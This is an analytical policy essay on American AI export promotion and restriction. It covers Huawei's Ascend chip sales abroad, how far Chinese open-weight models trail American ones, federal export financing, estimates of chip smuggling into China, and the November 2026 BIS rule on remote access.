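A Malaysian minister announced Huawei's 2025 deployment as the first outside China, but the government was already backing away from it when Fortune (2025) covered it that week. Two months later Huawei approached the Gulf states, which had just agreed to buy well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years, according to a Bloomberg story in Advisor Perspectives (2025). A few thousand older Huawei chips would hardly have mattered to them. Huawei's plan for Ascend chips in Latin America is vaguer. The head of its cloud business there told the South China Morning Post that the 950 family was still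 at an early stage even in China (Patrick, 2026).

Egypt is the closest case so far to an open contest. Huawei offered 1,408 of its top chips for training models and 600 more for running them, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). Together they would have had roughly the computing power of a few hundred top Nvidia chips, and the sale would have been the first confirmed export of Huawei's Ascend chips. The State Department tried to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo.

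After Xi left, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200 MW data center built on Nvidia technology. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, treats this as an American win. It probably was, but it may not have been the contract Huawei was seeking. A 200 MW site could hold 64,000 to 100,000 Nvidia chips, many times what Huawei had offered, and Egypt could still buy a small Huawei system as well. The $1 billion may cover only the building or a first stage, since the computing equipment alone would cost about $4 billion at the price per megawatt of Humain's AMD systems.

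The Egyptian contest supports one part of the promoters' case, that Washington can win customers by making an offer. It is weaker evidence about caps, because Egypt had an American offer when it chose.

Malaysia also complicates the argument. In September 2026 its government was leaning toward Huawei's 910C for a national AI project, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). Most shipments of American chips to Malaysia, even of the best ones, needed no license at that time, so no cap was pushing the country toward Huawei. The project is meant to give Malaysia more control over national data, according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A government with that aim might want a non-American supplier even if the United States put no limits on sales.

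Huawei's few sales abroad don't prove that foreigners dislike its chips. The Trump administration warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere in the world could violate American export rules, so some governments may have wanted Huawei chips but avoided them to prevent a dispute with Washington. The production estimates are better evidence than the sales record, because American threats to customers don't directly affect how much memory China can make.

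Huawei opened a cloud service to foreign customers on 30 November, which lets it sell them AI computing without shipping them hardware. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) does not give the location of the chips. If they are in China, Huawei doesn't have to export any, but the service still uses the same short supply, and a government that wants its data kept in its own country would presumably object.

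### Chinese models have no such shortage

Models are a different matter. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, no factory limits how many people can use it.

The best of these models are also close to the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each open-weight model on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

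The gap depends on when it is measured as well as on the models. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open model comes out. It also excludes unreleased models that companies use privately.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI's own index shows an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Training a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, can inflate its score. Three months is therefore probably the low end of the true gap for work that doesn't resemble a published test.

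Many buyers would accept a gap of three months, or even eight, so for models the promoters are mostly right about what a refused customer would do. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off every foreign national from its newest models in June 2026, a customer abroad could have switched to an open-weight model about four months behind, by Epoch AI's average. The customer could also have stayed with an American supplier, since older closed models and American open-weight models remained available. But the best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the closed frontier by 177 days on Raschka's measure, so a buyer who insisted on American weights would be about three months further behind than one who did not.

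Price also favors Chinese models, though less than people often assume. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

It is much harder to say how many people outside China use Chinese models. The America First Policy Institute says more than 40 percent of smartphone users in Africa have them as the default, because Transsion, the continent's largest phone seller, built DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models into its phones in 2025. That figure measures what is installed rather than what people use. Transsion is also a Chinese company, based in Shenzhen, so its decision is not an example of African buyers turning to China because Washington had refused them. An American company could compete for those users by offering phone makers a cheap model, but a data center package would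 do little to help it.

### Which layers are hard to leave

If early sales lock customers in, the effect should differ a great deal from one layer of the stack to another.

| Layer | What a customer has to do to switch | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their software | Buy new hardware and adapt programs to it | High for training models, lower for running them |
| Cloud services | Move data, retrain staff, end or wait out contracts | Fairly high |
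| A model behind an interface | Change an address and a model name, then retest | Low |

Chips come with the strongest lock-in. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, is years less mature, which can make Huawei's chips hard to train on. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. A foreign ministry with a small technical staff would probably do no better.

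Running a finished model is easier than training one, and DeepSeek now runs its latest models on Huawei's 950 line. Huawei's prices also look better for this kind of work. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two are level on memory speed per dollar, which often matters more when a model is producing text. If the $20,000 does not include Huawei's recent price rise, Nvidia would be ahead on both measures. Many small buyers want to run models rather than train large ones, so CUDA ties them to Nvidia less than it ties a research laboratory.

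Rose describes how a government becomes locked in to one company's cloud services as engineers train on the company's tools, the government signs maintenance contracts, and other systems come to depend on the company's data formats. He is writing about Chinese vendors, but the same would happen with American ones. His account seems plausible, although he gives no figures for what any government has paid to switch.

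Models are much easier to replace. Willison tried Kimi with a tool that works with any service copying OpenAI's interface, and he only had to supply a web address, a key and the model's name. Switching a real application takes more work, since someone has to check that the new model handles the old instructions well, but it is still closer to a week's work than to rebuilding a data center.

The argument for selling American AI widely needs China to be able to supply the same layer of the AI stack, and customers to have trouble switching away once it does. Customers would find it hard to leave Chinese chips, but Huawei has few to sell. China can supply models to everyone, but a customer who picks Kimi this year can pick an American model next year. Both conditions might hold for cloud services and small chip orders.

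The promoters' best reply is that Huawei could supply large foreign projects by 2030, and countries where Nvidia's software is already the standard would then have less reason to switch. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That prospect is a serious reason to sell abroad before 2030, but it doesn't make any particular sale urgent. If Washington delayed a very large order from 2026 to 2027, Huawei would not be much better able to fill it.

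### Running Chinese models on American chips

Buyers can combine American and Chinese technology instead of choosing one country's whole stack. Kimi and DeepSeek's models run on Nvidia chips, and Chinese developers still train their best models mostly on those chips. The Exports Program keeps Chinese models out of the packages it designates, but a customer with its own servers could presumably download one after delivery.

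Selling chips may not spread American AI as a whole. A chip sale brings in revenue and extends the use of CUDA, but it also gives the buyer the hardware to run Chinese models at scale. Refusing the sale would not obviously drive the buyer to Chinese models either, because without the chips it could run fewer models of any kind. If Washington mainly cares which models other countries use, the price and openness of American models probably matter more than how many chips it approves for export.

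Someone who cares mainly about chips can take the opposite view, because each Chinese model that runs well on Nvidia hardware is another reason to buy that hardware. That could change if Chinese developers began designing for Huawei first. A popular model that ran best on Huawei's Ascend chips would create demand for those chips abroad, drawing customers who had chosen only a model toward Chinese hardware too. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could improve Huawei's software by working closely with the company, but that this process is at an early stage.

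Gulf buyers already mix suppliers. Lee reports that Chinese technology companies have made dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, in areas such as Arabic speech recognition, smart cities and surveillance. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture. Both countries then bought their big computing clusters from American companies. Years of using Chinese applications did not lock them into Chinese chips, so there is some reason to doubt that American chips will lock them into American applications.

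### Evidence that would settle it

More contested tenders would help if someone recorded what each side offered, when it could deliver, how much government finance came with the offer, and why the buyer decided as it did. The record would also need to show whether the American chips required a license and how long the buyer expected to wait for one. A Huawei win over an American bid that was available immediately would suggest that price or politics decided the matter. If Huawei won because Washington had not yet issued a license, that would directly support the promoters' case.

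The Star's *US to impose new export licence requirements on advanced chips to Malaysia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington announced license requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. The rule is a new test of whether restrictions push buyers to China. Malaysia first responded by telling data centers to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose from a dispute with Washington. If Malaysia now signs with Huawei for its national project, promoters of wide sales will probably blame the new rule, but the government was already leaning toward Huawei two months earlier. The other four countries and Malaysia's private data centers will be a clearer test. To show that the rule pushed buyers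 to China, they would have to order Huawei chips in quantity, and Huawei would have to deliver them.

BIS could provide some of the best evidence, because it knows which buyers it has refused or kept waiting since 2023. Without naming them, it could publish how many later bought from Huawei, how many rented computing power abroad, and how many simply waited.

It is unclear which models people run in countries that have bought large numbers of American chips. If the UAE's clusters ran mostly American models while similar customers elsewhere used Chinese ones, the full-stack argument would be much stronger. G42's monitoring system is supposed to track every workload on its clusters, so someone may already be collecting this data for one of the most important buyers.

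## The case for government support only where it changes the outcome

Some analysts agree with the promoters that Washington should help sell American AI abroad but think the help will go to the wrong sales. In Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) call the program's strategic logic sound but see a risk that it will end up "claiming credit for deals U.S. firms were going to close anyway". Two Washington think tanks, the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had made similar arguments to Commerce in December 2025. IFP published its comments as a report the following March, and CNAS set out its view in *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025).

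### What additionality measures

Public support has "additionality" if it changes what happens. The critics would reserve it for deals that matter strategically and that companies would not make alone. A rough way to put a number on the second condition is:

extra exports = (chance of the sale with support − chance without it) × value of the sale

The figures below are invented.

| | Huge data center in a rich state | Small system in a poorer country |
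|---|---|---|
| Value of the sale | $10 billion | $60 million |
| Chance without support | 95 percent | 20 percent |
| Chance with support | 97 percent | 60 percent |
| Extra exports expected | $200 million | $24 million |
| Federal lending | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Extra exports per dollar lent | 10 cents | 60 cents |

The big data center still adds more exports in total. The small system is the better choice only if public money is scarce, and IFP thinks it is. By its count, the two main federal lenders have about $305 billion to commit over six years, for everything from railways to mines. That is about $51 billion a year, or 8 percent of the $650 billion that IFP says the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026. US officials also have limited time. They spent about a year on high-level talks with the UAE before the May 2025 announcements, and they can't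 do that for dozens of countries at once.

Measuring additionality after a deal is harder. IFP suggests counting a project's computing power per federal dollar, after scaling it down to the government's share of the financing. Unfortunately, the federal money cancels out. If C is the computing power, G the government's money and T the total cost, the measure is:

(C × G/T) ÷ G = C/T

That measure is only the computing power the project bought per dollar. A loan that made a deal possible would score the same as one a rich company took because it was cheap. IFP offers this as one simple approach and also recommends the more detailed methods development banks use.

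### A rich buyer and a poorer one

The U.S. Department of Commerce has cleared Qatar to buy tens of billions of dollars of American chips. Qatar is rich enough to pay for a data center itself, so a federal loan would change very little, but the sale can't legally happen without an export license. Whether government support changes the outcome can therefore depend on the kind of support, even within a single deal. IFP would keep scarce resources such as financing away from the Gulf, where large American investments are already under way.

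A poorer government may not find a bank willing to lend on reasonable terms. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, an April 2026 essay, argues that American companies do well through ordinary commercial channels in robust markets, but that state-backed finance helps Chinese companies where capital is scarce. The hardware can be small. IFP describes Chinese "all-in-one" machines that combine chips, software and open models. Huawei and the Chinese company iFlytek advertise one with 16 chips to nearly 70 countries. Selling one machine to each of 70 countries would take only 1,120 chips, although it is unclear whether the companies have sold any outside China.

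The closest real case is a national data center in Côte d'Ivoire. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) approved a $66 million guarantee for it in August 2025, according to EXIM's *Export-Import Bank of the United States Board of Directors Approves Nearly $514 Million* (2025). The exporter was Cybastion, a small company in Washington. A guarantee commits EXIM to repay the lender if the borrower defaults, which can persuade a bank to make a loan it would otherwise refuse.

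EXIM said the deal displaced Chinese competition, and it later called its financing "instrumental" (EXIM, 2026). That is plausible for a small exporter selling to a West African government. But the bank was judging its own work, and it did not name the Chinese rival or describe the rival's terms. The data center will host government digital systems, and neither announcement mentions AI.

### What the critics dislike about the design

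The Commerce Department let applicants choose their markets. Winter-Levy and Tawil think the government should make that choice, because companies will naturally look for the easiest customers. Their example is an AI data center in South Korea, the first project marketed as part of the program. South Korea is a close ally where American suppliers were already well established.

Winter-Levy and Tawil also find the selection criteria too loose. Commerce explained its four factors in fewer than 70 words and never defined "national interest". It asked applicants what help they wanted, but not what would happen without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil would have each company name the specific obstacle blocking a deal and explain why a federal tool would remove it, and officials would then check the claim.

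Foreign governments had little say in what the packages contained. Many want American technology without looking dependent on Washington, and an official American label can make that harder. Winter-Levy and Tawil cite France's decision to put its Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud, which led to years of argument over whether the US government could access the data. France eventually moved to a domestic supplier. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) suggests that the program's success may depend on how it handles such worries.

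If buyers don't help design the packages, companies may assemble ones that nobody wants. IFP points to Kenya, where Microsoft and G42 announced a 1 GW data center in May 2024 with strong support from both governments. Construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because there were too few customers.

Kenya is also a problem for the additionality test. Companies would probably not have planned a data center that size there without government encouragement, so the support may well have changed their plans. Winter-Levy and Tawil concede that the deals most in need of help are the most likely to become "white elephants". They would therefore also require evidence that the buyer is serious, a business plan and a supplier with a good record. Those checks would screen out some bad projects, but they would also favor deals that private lenders might have financed anyway.

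### Where the critics would send the money

All three proposals favor "swing" markets, where American and Chinese suppliers are competing and the government has not committed to either side. IFP gives the most precise rule. It looks for countries with:

- a projected economy of more than $150 billion in 2030 and more than 50 million people
- a score of at least 50 percent for technology on the China Index, a measure of Chinese influence
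- a policy of hedging between Washington and Beijing

Eleven countries pass, and IFP would prioritize nine of them, dropping Mexico and Pakistan. Its examples of contested markets include Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. IFP would start with a few large countries and add a handful of smaller deals, perhaps in Thailand or the Philippines, to get early results.

The proposals differ on how openly to prioritize markets. Winter-Levy and Tawil want Commerce to publish a list of priority markets. CNAS would offer a positive message to every country while concentrating resources on a few. CNAS's approach is probably better diplomacy, given how governments reacted to the Diffusion Rule's tiers, but companies would not know where to look if the list were private.

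On financing, Winter-Levy and Tawil want the government to start deals only rarely. When it does, officials would write up the foreign partner's needs so that American companies could bid to meet them. The partner would choose the winner from these American offers, and federal lenders would support that bid.

IFP would let a single American company take part without forming a consortium. It also prefers cloud services run by American companies to chip sales, because cloud services are quicker to start, can grow with demand, and let the operator check customers and cut off access. For governments worried about sovereignty, it suggests data centers inside the country and "confidential computing", which protects data while a chip is processing it. Buyers could also get tools to test American models themselves.

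For packages that give foreign buyers direct access to large amounts of computing power, IFP recommends a common set of security terms:

- a security plan for staff, buildings and networks
- a promise not to divert the equipment to military or surveillance uses
- limits on moving or reselling it
- records of where the hardware is, and prompt reports of any problems
- audits by BIS

Riskier destinations would also have to meet stricter cybersecurity standards and use chips that can report their location. Small orders would stay almost free of restrictions. CNAS proposes scaling each company's duties to its place in the AI stack, so an application developer would have to do less than a chip supplier.

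IFP's practical argument for these terms was that export rules could tighten suddenly and catch projects unprepared. That happened in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security required licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. IFP had suggested Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand as early markets for the program, and warned about smuggling through Malaysia and Indonesia.

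The license requirement exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS has in effect made it easier for an American company to run the data center, which is the arrangement IFP prefers, than for a local operator to buy the chips.

### What federal lenders can finance

The two main federal lenders are EXIM and the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC). Neither mainly gives money away.

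| | EXIM | DFC |
|---|---|---|
| Main tools | Insurance, loan guarantees, direct loans | Loans, equity, political risk insurance |
| What it could support in AI | Foreign purchases of cloud systems, security tools or data center equipment | Investment in a foreign data center |
| Important limit | Needs a reasonable assurance of repayment | Must divide its money among AI, minerals, energy and other projects |
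| Overall ceiling | $135 billion | $205 billion |

Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) reports that EXIM would likely use insurance or guarantees for shorter deals, such as purchases of cybersecurity software, and could use loans to support the construction of a data center. For sensitive technology such as advanced chips, Commerce must approve any specific licenses before EXIM can complete the financing, as Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in May 2026.

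EXIM had used only about $34 billion of its ceiling, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*, and a proposed renewal of its authority could raise the ceiling to $205 billion. But IFP notes that EXIM's leaders have signaled that energy and minerals projects could use all of the remaining $100 billion.

In May 2026 EXIM launched ExportAI, now called ExportSI, to make AI deals easier. The bank accepts a simpler statement of where a product's parts come from. For exports that Commerce has designated, it can also count more foreign-made parts toward the amount it finances. In EXIM's example, this raises support by more than $80 million, from roughly $240 million to $320 million. This benefits packages built around chips from Taiwan. Designated exporters now get better financing terms as well as a quicker referral.

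The DFC's old rules required it to give priority to low- and lower-middle-income economies and to obtain a special certification to support upper-middle-income ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC)* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *US DFC Targets AI, Minerals in Expansion* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the agency's head of investments was planning AI data centers and projects in countries as rich as Canada and Australia. Lending there would usually be hard to justify under the additionality test, since a sound data center project in Canada can probably find private money.

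As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that either agency had financed any of the 33 designated packages. EXIM's known deals are mostly for related projects. Besides the national data center, it backed a project to digitalize a ministry in Côte d'Ivoire, with Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft among the prospective suppliers, according to EXIM's *Export-Import Bank of the United States Board of Directors Approves Nearly $47* (2025). It approved both before the Exports Program launched. The DFC has no publicly known AI data center deal, but it may have made one without disclosing it. *DFC board approves new Africa deals, but keeps details private* (Saldinger, 2026) reports that the agency approved new investments in February 2026 without disclosing their number or value.

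On 4 December, Political Wire's *U.S. Eyes Aid for Data Centers in El Salvador and Turkey* (2026) quoted a Washington Sun report that EXIM and the DFC were considering subsidies for American companies to build data centers in El Salvador. The Sun pointed out that President Trump has opposed American companies building data centers abroad. El Salvador, with about six million people, is far too small for IFP's priority list. A project there could still be worthwhile, but a large one would need the evidence of demand that was missing in Kenya.

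### How officials and companies defend the program

The administration has a wider aim than the critics do. When Commerce announced the program's new phase in March 2026, its under secretary for international trade, William Kimmitt, said American leadership depends on "our ability to export our AI to allies around the world", according to the International Trade Administration. A data center in South Korea is a success if the aim is to keep allies using American technology, but probably a waste of the program's time if the aim is to win over undecided countries.

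Officials also point to results. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits government advocacy with $383 billion in business of all kinds since January 2025, five times the total for the same period under Biden. The figure measures how much business officials supported, not how much American companies would have lost without their help. IFP cites better evidence, a 2023 study which found that the DFC's political risk insurance contracts had brought in $2 billion of private capital that would not otherwise have come.

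Companies have mostly asked for more help. Cybastion's chief executive said EXIM financing helps American companies expand in emerging markets. The 78 applications are evidence that many other companies wanted what the program offers, but not that they needed it.

Kennedy (2025), who directs a strategic competition initiative at New York University, makes the best argument for a lighter test in *America AI Exports Program Comments*. He thinks the program will fail if American financing can't match the speed and simplicity of subsidized Chinese offers. He wants officials to set standards "without picking winners" and give priority to security partners and countries with plenty of energy, criteria that fit South Korea and the Gulf better than most swing states. A long inquiry into whether a company needs help could lose a sale. But officials can ask what is blocking the deal without much delay,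 and a company that can't answer probably doesn't need a federal loan.

### What the November changes fix

The 33 designations do little to address the complaints about strategy. Several of the known leaders, including Salesforce, already sell widely abroad, and Commerce does not appear to have published a list of priority markets. Choosing many packages is fairly harmless while designation mainly means being listed. It matters more once EXIM gives designated exports better terms, because a weak test at Commerce can then affect who gets public financing. EXIM's own credit check won't correct this, since the borrowers most likely to repay are often the ones who could borrow elsewhere.

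The on-demand route handles unwanted bundles much better. Companies can apply for specific opportunities based on demand already identified abroad, according to a Commerce statement in Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). The buyer should also have more influence because it is already there to negotiate.

However, the route does not direct companies toward contested markets, and it could lead the government to support more sales that would have happened anyway. A company with a named buyer and a business plan is already close to a sale, so it may need less help than one trying to enter a new country. Commerce can address this by asking on-demand applicants what is stopping the sale and referring deals to EXIM or the DFC only when the obstacle is financing.

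## The case for tighter limits, and whether exported computing power can be kept from China

Winter-Levy and Tawil, IFP and CNAS disagree with the administration about which AI exports should get help. Many members of Congress have a more basic objection. They think the United States is giving up computing power it should keep, and that Chinese companies already use some of what it sells abroad.

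### Why computing power might be worth keeping

Chinese developers publish models only months behind the best American ones, but they are short of chips. Blablová and Rahman write in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia hardware. Huawei makes too few chips to make up the shortage. An Nvidia chip is therefore probably worth more to a Chinese developer than to almost any other buyer, because the others can order more.

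The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, adds that DeepSeek's chief executive has called export controls the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress. It argues that every chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for an American company, which is probably true while a memory shortage limits Nvidia's output. But some of the fund's figures are out of date. It puts Huawei's output at 200,000 chips a year, a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates for 2025.

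The worry extends to friendly countries. If the UAE ever fills its 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, the site will hold 1.6 to 2.5 million chips, equivalent to roughly 4 to 6 million H100s. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use and arrives at about 2.8 million. The campus could therefore have more computing power than all of China had at the time of that count.

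A government that hosts such a site controls the land, the electricity and the police. It could demand a bigger share of the computing power, or threaten the site during an unrelated dispute with Washington. The Diffusion Rule dealt with this by barring approved global operators from putting more than a set share of their computing power in any one country. Nothing in the November 2026 rule replaces that limit.

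Supporters of the Gulf agreements reply that security terms and American operators contain the risk. Their argument is fairly convincing on theft. A full rack of Nvidia's newest chips weighs more than a ton and needs liquid cooling, so it is hard to smuggle out of a guarded building, and an operator such as Microsoft or Oracle would notice if one stopped responding. A government that seized a whole site would also lose Nvidia's support and spare parts, and its chips would be outdated within a few years.

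The reply is weaker when the pressure comes from the host government. A license condition binds the company that holds the license, but it doesn't give an American engineer in Abu Dhabi any power over the local authorities. G42 also no longer needs a license for new chips. How much this matters depends on how far Washington can trust the UAE over ten or twenty years, which can't be judged from chip counts.

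In Congress, the concern is mostly about China and is shared by both parties. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the opening statements at a hearing on 3 December. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and said he wanted the door to China "slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk.

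### How many chips smugglers have moved

A smuggler usually works through a company in a country where the sale is legal. The company orders servers, says they are for its own data center, and passes them to brokers who ship them to China. Selling them there breaks no Chinese law, so dealers can advertise. Researchers for CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. That implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can easily advertise chips they don't have, or the same chips as another dealer.

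Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China, which it calculates in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the chips in indictments and news investigations, subtracts some for allegations that may be false, and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of dealers by how many chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers.

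The median estimate for the end of 2025 is 530,000 H100 equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of the uncertainty on the export side comes from one number, the share of smuggling that investigators or journalists detect:

total smuggled = chips in known cases that reached China ÷ share detected

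The known cases come to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Suppose half of those arrived, a share chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 176,000 |
| 25 percent | 564,000 |
| 10 percent | 1.4 million |

This is close to Epoch AI's own results for the export side. Its central estimate of the detection rate, 25 percent, draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

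Other estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. The three estimates roughly agree, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI based much of its model of the Chinese market on the same CNAS work. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical dealer sells, the error probably affects all three.

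Two of the twelve known cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89 percent of the computing power. Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department indicted several of its employees, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware through a front company. The indictment traces only $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that brokers sent most of the servers there. A single new case like this can change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro news.

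Trade records provide a partial check on smuggling that doesn't depend on counting dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have much more reason to mislead Malaysian customs than Chinese customs, so the $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. But countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and some of these servers may already be in the case totals.

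Computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of the computing power inside China. Sellers tend to quote the first figure, and people who worry about China tend to quote the second.

None of the twelve cases involves one of the big Gulf operators. That is only mildly reassuring, because G42 and Humain had no approval to buy advanced chips until November 2025. But it suggests that smuggling is mostly separate from the worry about huge foreign campuses. The known smugglers used brokers, server makers and small cloud companies, which are much harder to inspect than a campus of 10 square miles.

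### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore, founded in 2023, with data centers in Malaysia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI uses. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000, more than a third, unaccounted for.

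The missing chips could be in China, but they could also have been in a warehouse, on a ship or waiting for a building to get power. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect the company of passing chips on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) gives a much larger figure, $12 billion, for the deals with Nvidia that Megaspeed executive Alice Huang reportedly helped arrange. The two figures may not conflict, since the smaller one covers only hardware that had arrived by late 2025.

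On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

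Huang placed the problem further down the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to manufacturers, which build them into computers for data centers and cloud companies. Those buyers then rent out the computing power. When Senator Andy Kim asked about renters with links to China's military, Huang answered that "they're not my customers". He called the difficulty of knowing the end users "a real problem for the world". That difficulty also benefits Nvidia, which is paid long before anyone finds out who is using the chips. But he is right that a chipmaker can't easily identify a cloud company's clients. Nvidia was still investigating affiliates of Megaspeed that it had learned about from recent news reports.

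Senator Katie Britt attacked another part of Nvidia's position, its support for openly selling older chips to China. BIS has reviewed applications for some of these sales case by case since January 2026. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Renting chips was legal until November

A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia instead of smuggling one. It sends its data and code to a data center there over the internet, trains a model, and downloads the weights. American law allowed this for years. In a 2009 opinion, BIS said that providing computing power over a network is not an export, because no controlled goods change hands. It repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

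Renting may have given China more computing power than smuggling has. ChinaTalk breaks its total down like this:

| Source of China's computing power | Central estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
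| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

By these figures, remote use and smuggling together provide just over half of China's computing power.

The top row is also the least certain. ChinaTalk added up clusters abroad that Chinese companies are known or thought to use, then applied a multiplier for clusters it hadn't found. The biggest uncertainty is a site that Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, have in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would say. A colleague separately estimated China's total from what its models would need and also got roughly 2.8 million. That supports the total but doesn't show how much comes from abroad.

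The time signals take to travel between China and a distant data center is probably not much of an obstacle to Chinese companies training large models there, though ChinaTalk doubts they can do so because of this delay. The heaviest data traffic during training is between chips in the same building, and it matters little if progress reports reach a developer in Beijing a tenth of a second later. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

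Renting is arguably a lesser problem than smuggling, which puts chips permanently out of reach. A rented chip stays outside China, where its owner can cut off the customer in a crisis, and the rent goes to a company that Washington can influence. But cutting off customers doesn't retrieve models they have already trained and downloaded.

### The remote access rule

BIS ended most of this freedom with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It said the rule was meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and repeated that the United States wants the world to adopt its technology (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told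 Stan that he had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. At 15,800 TPP each, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

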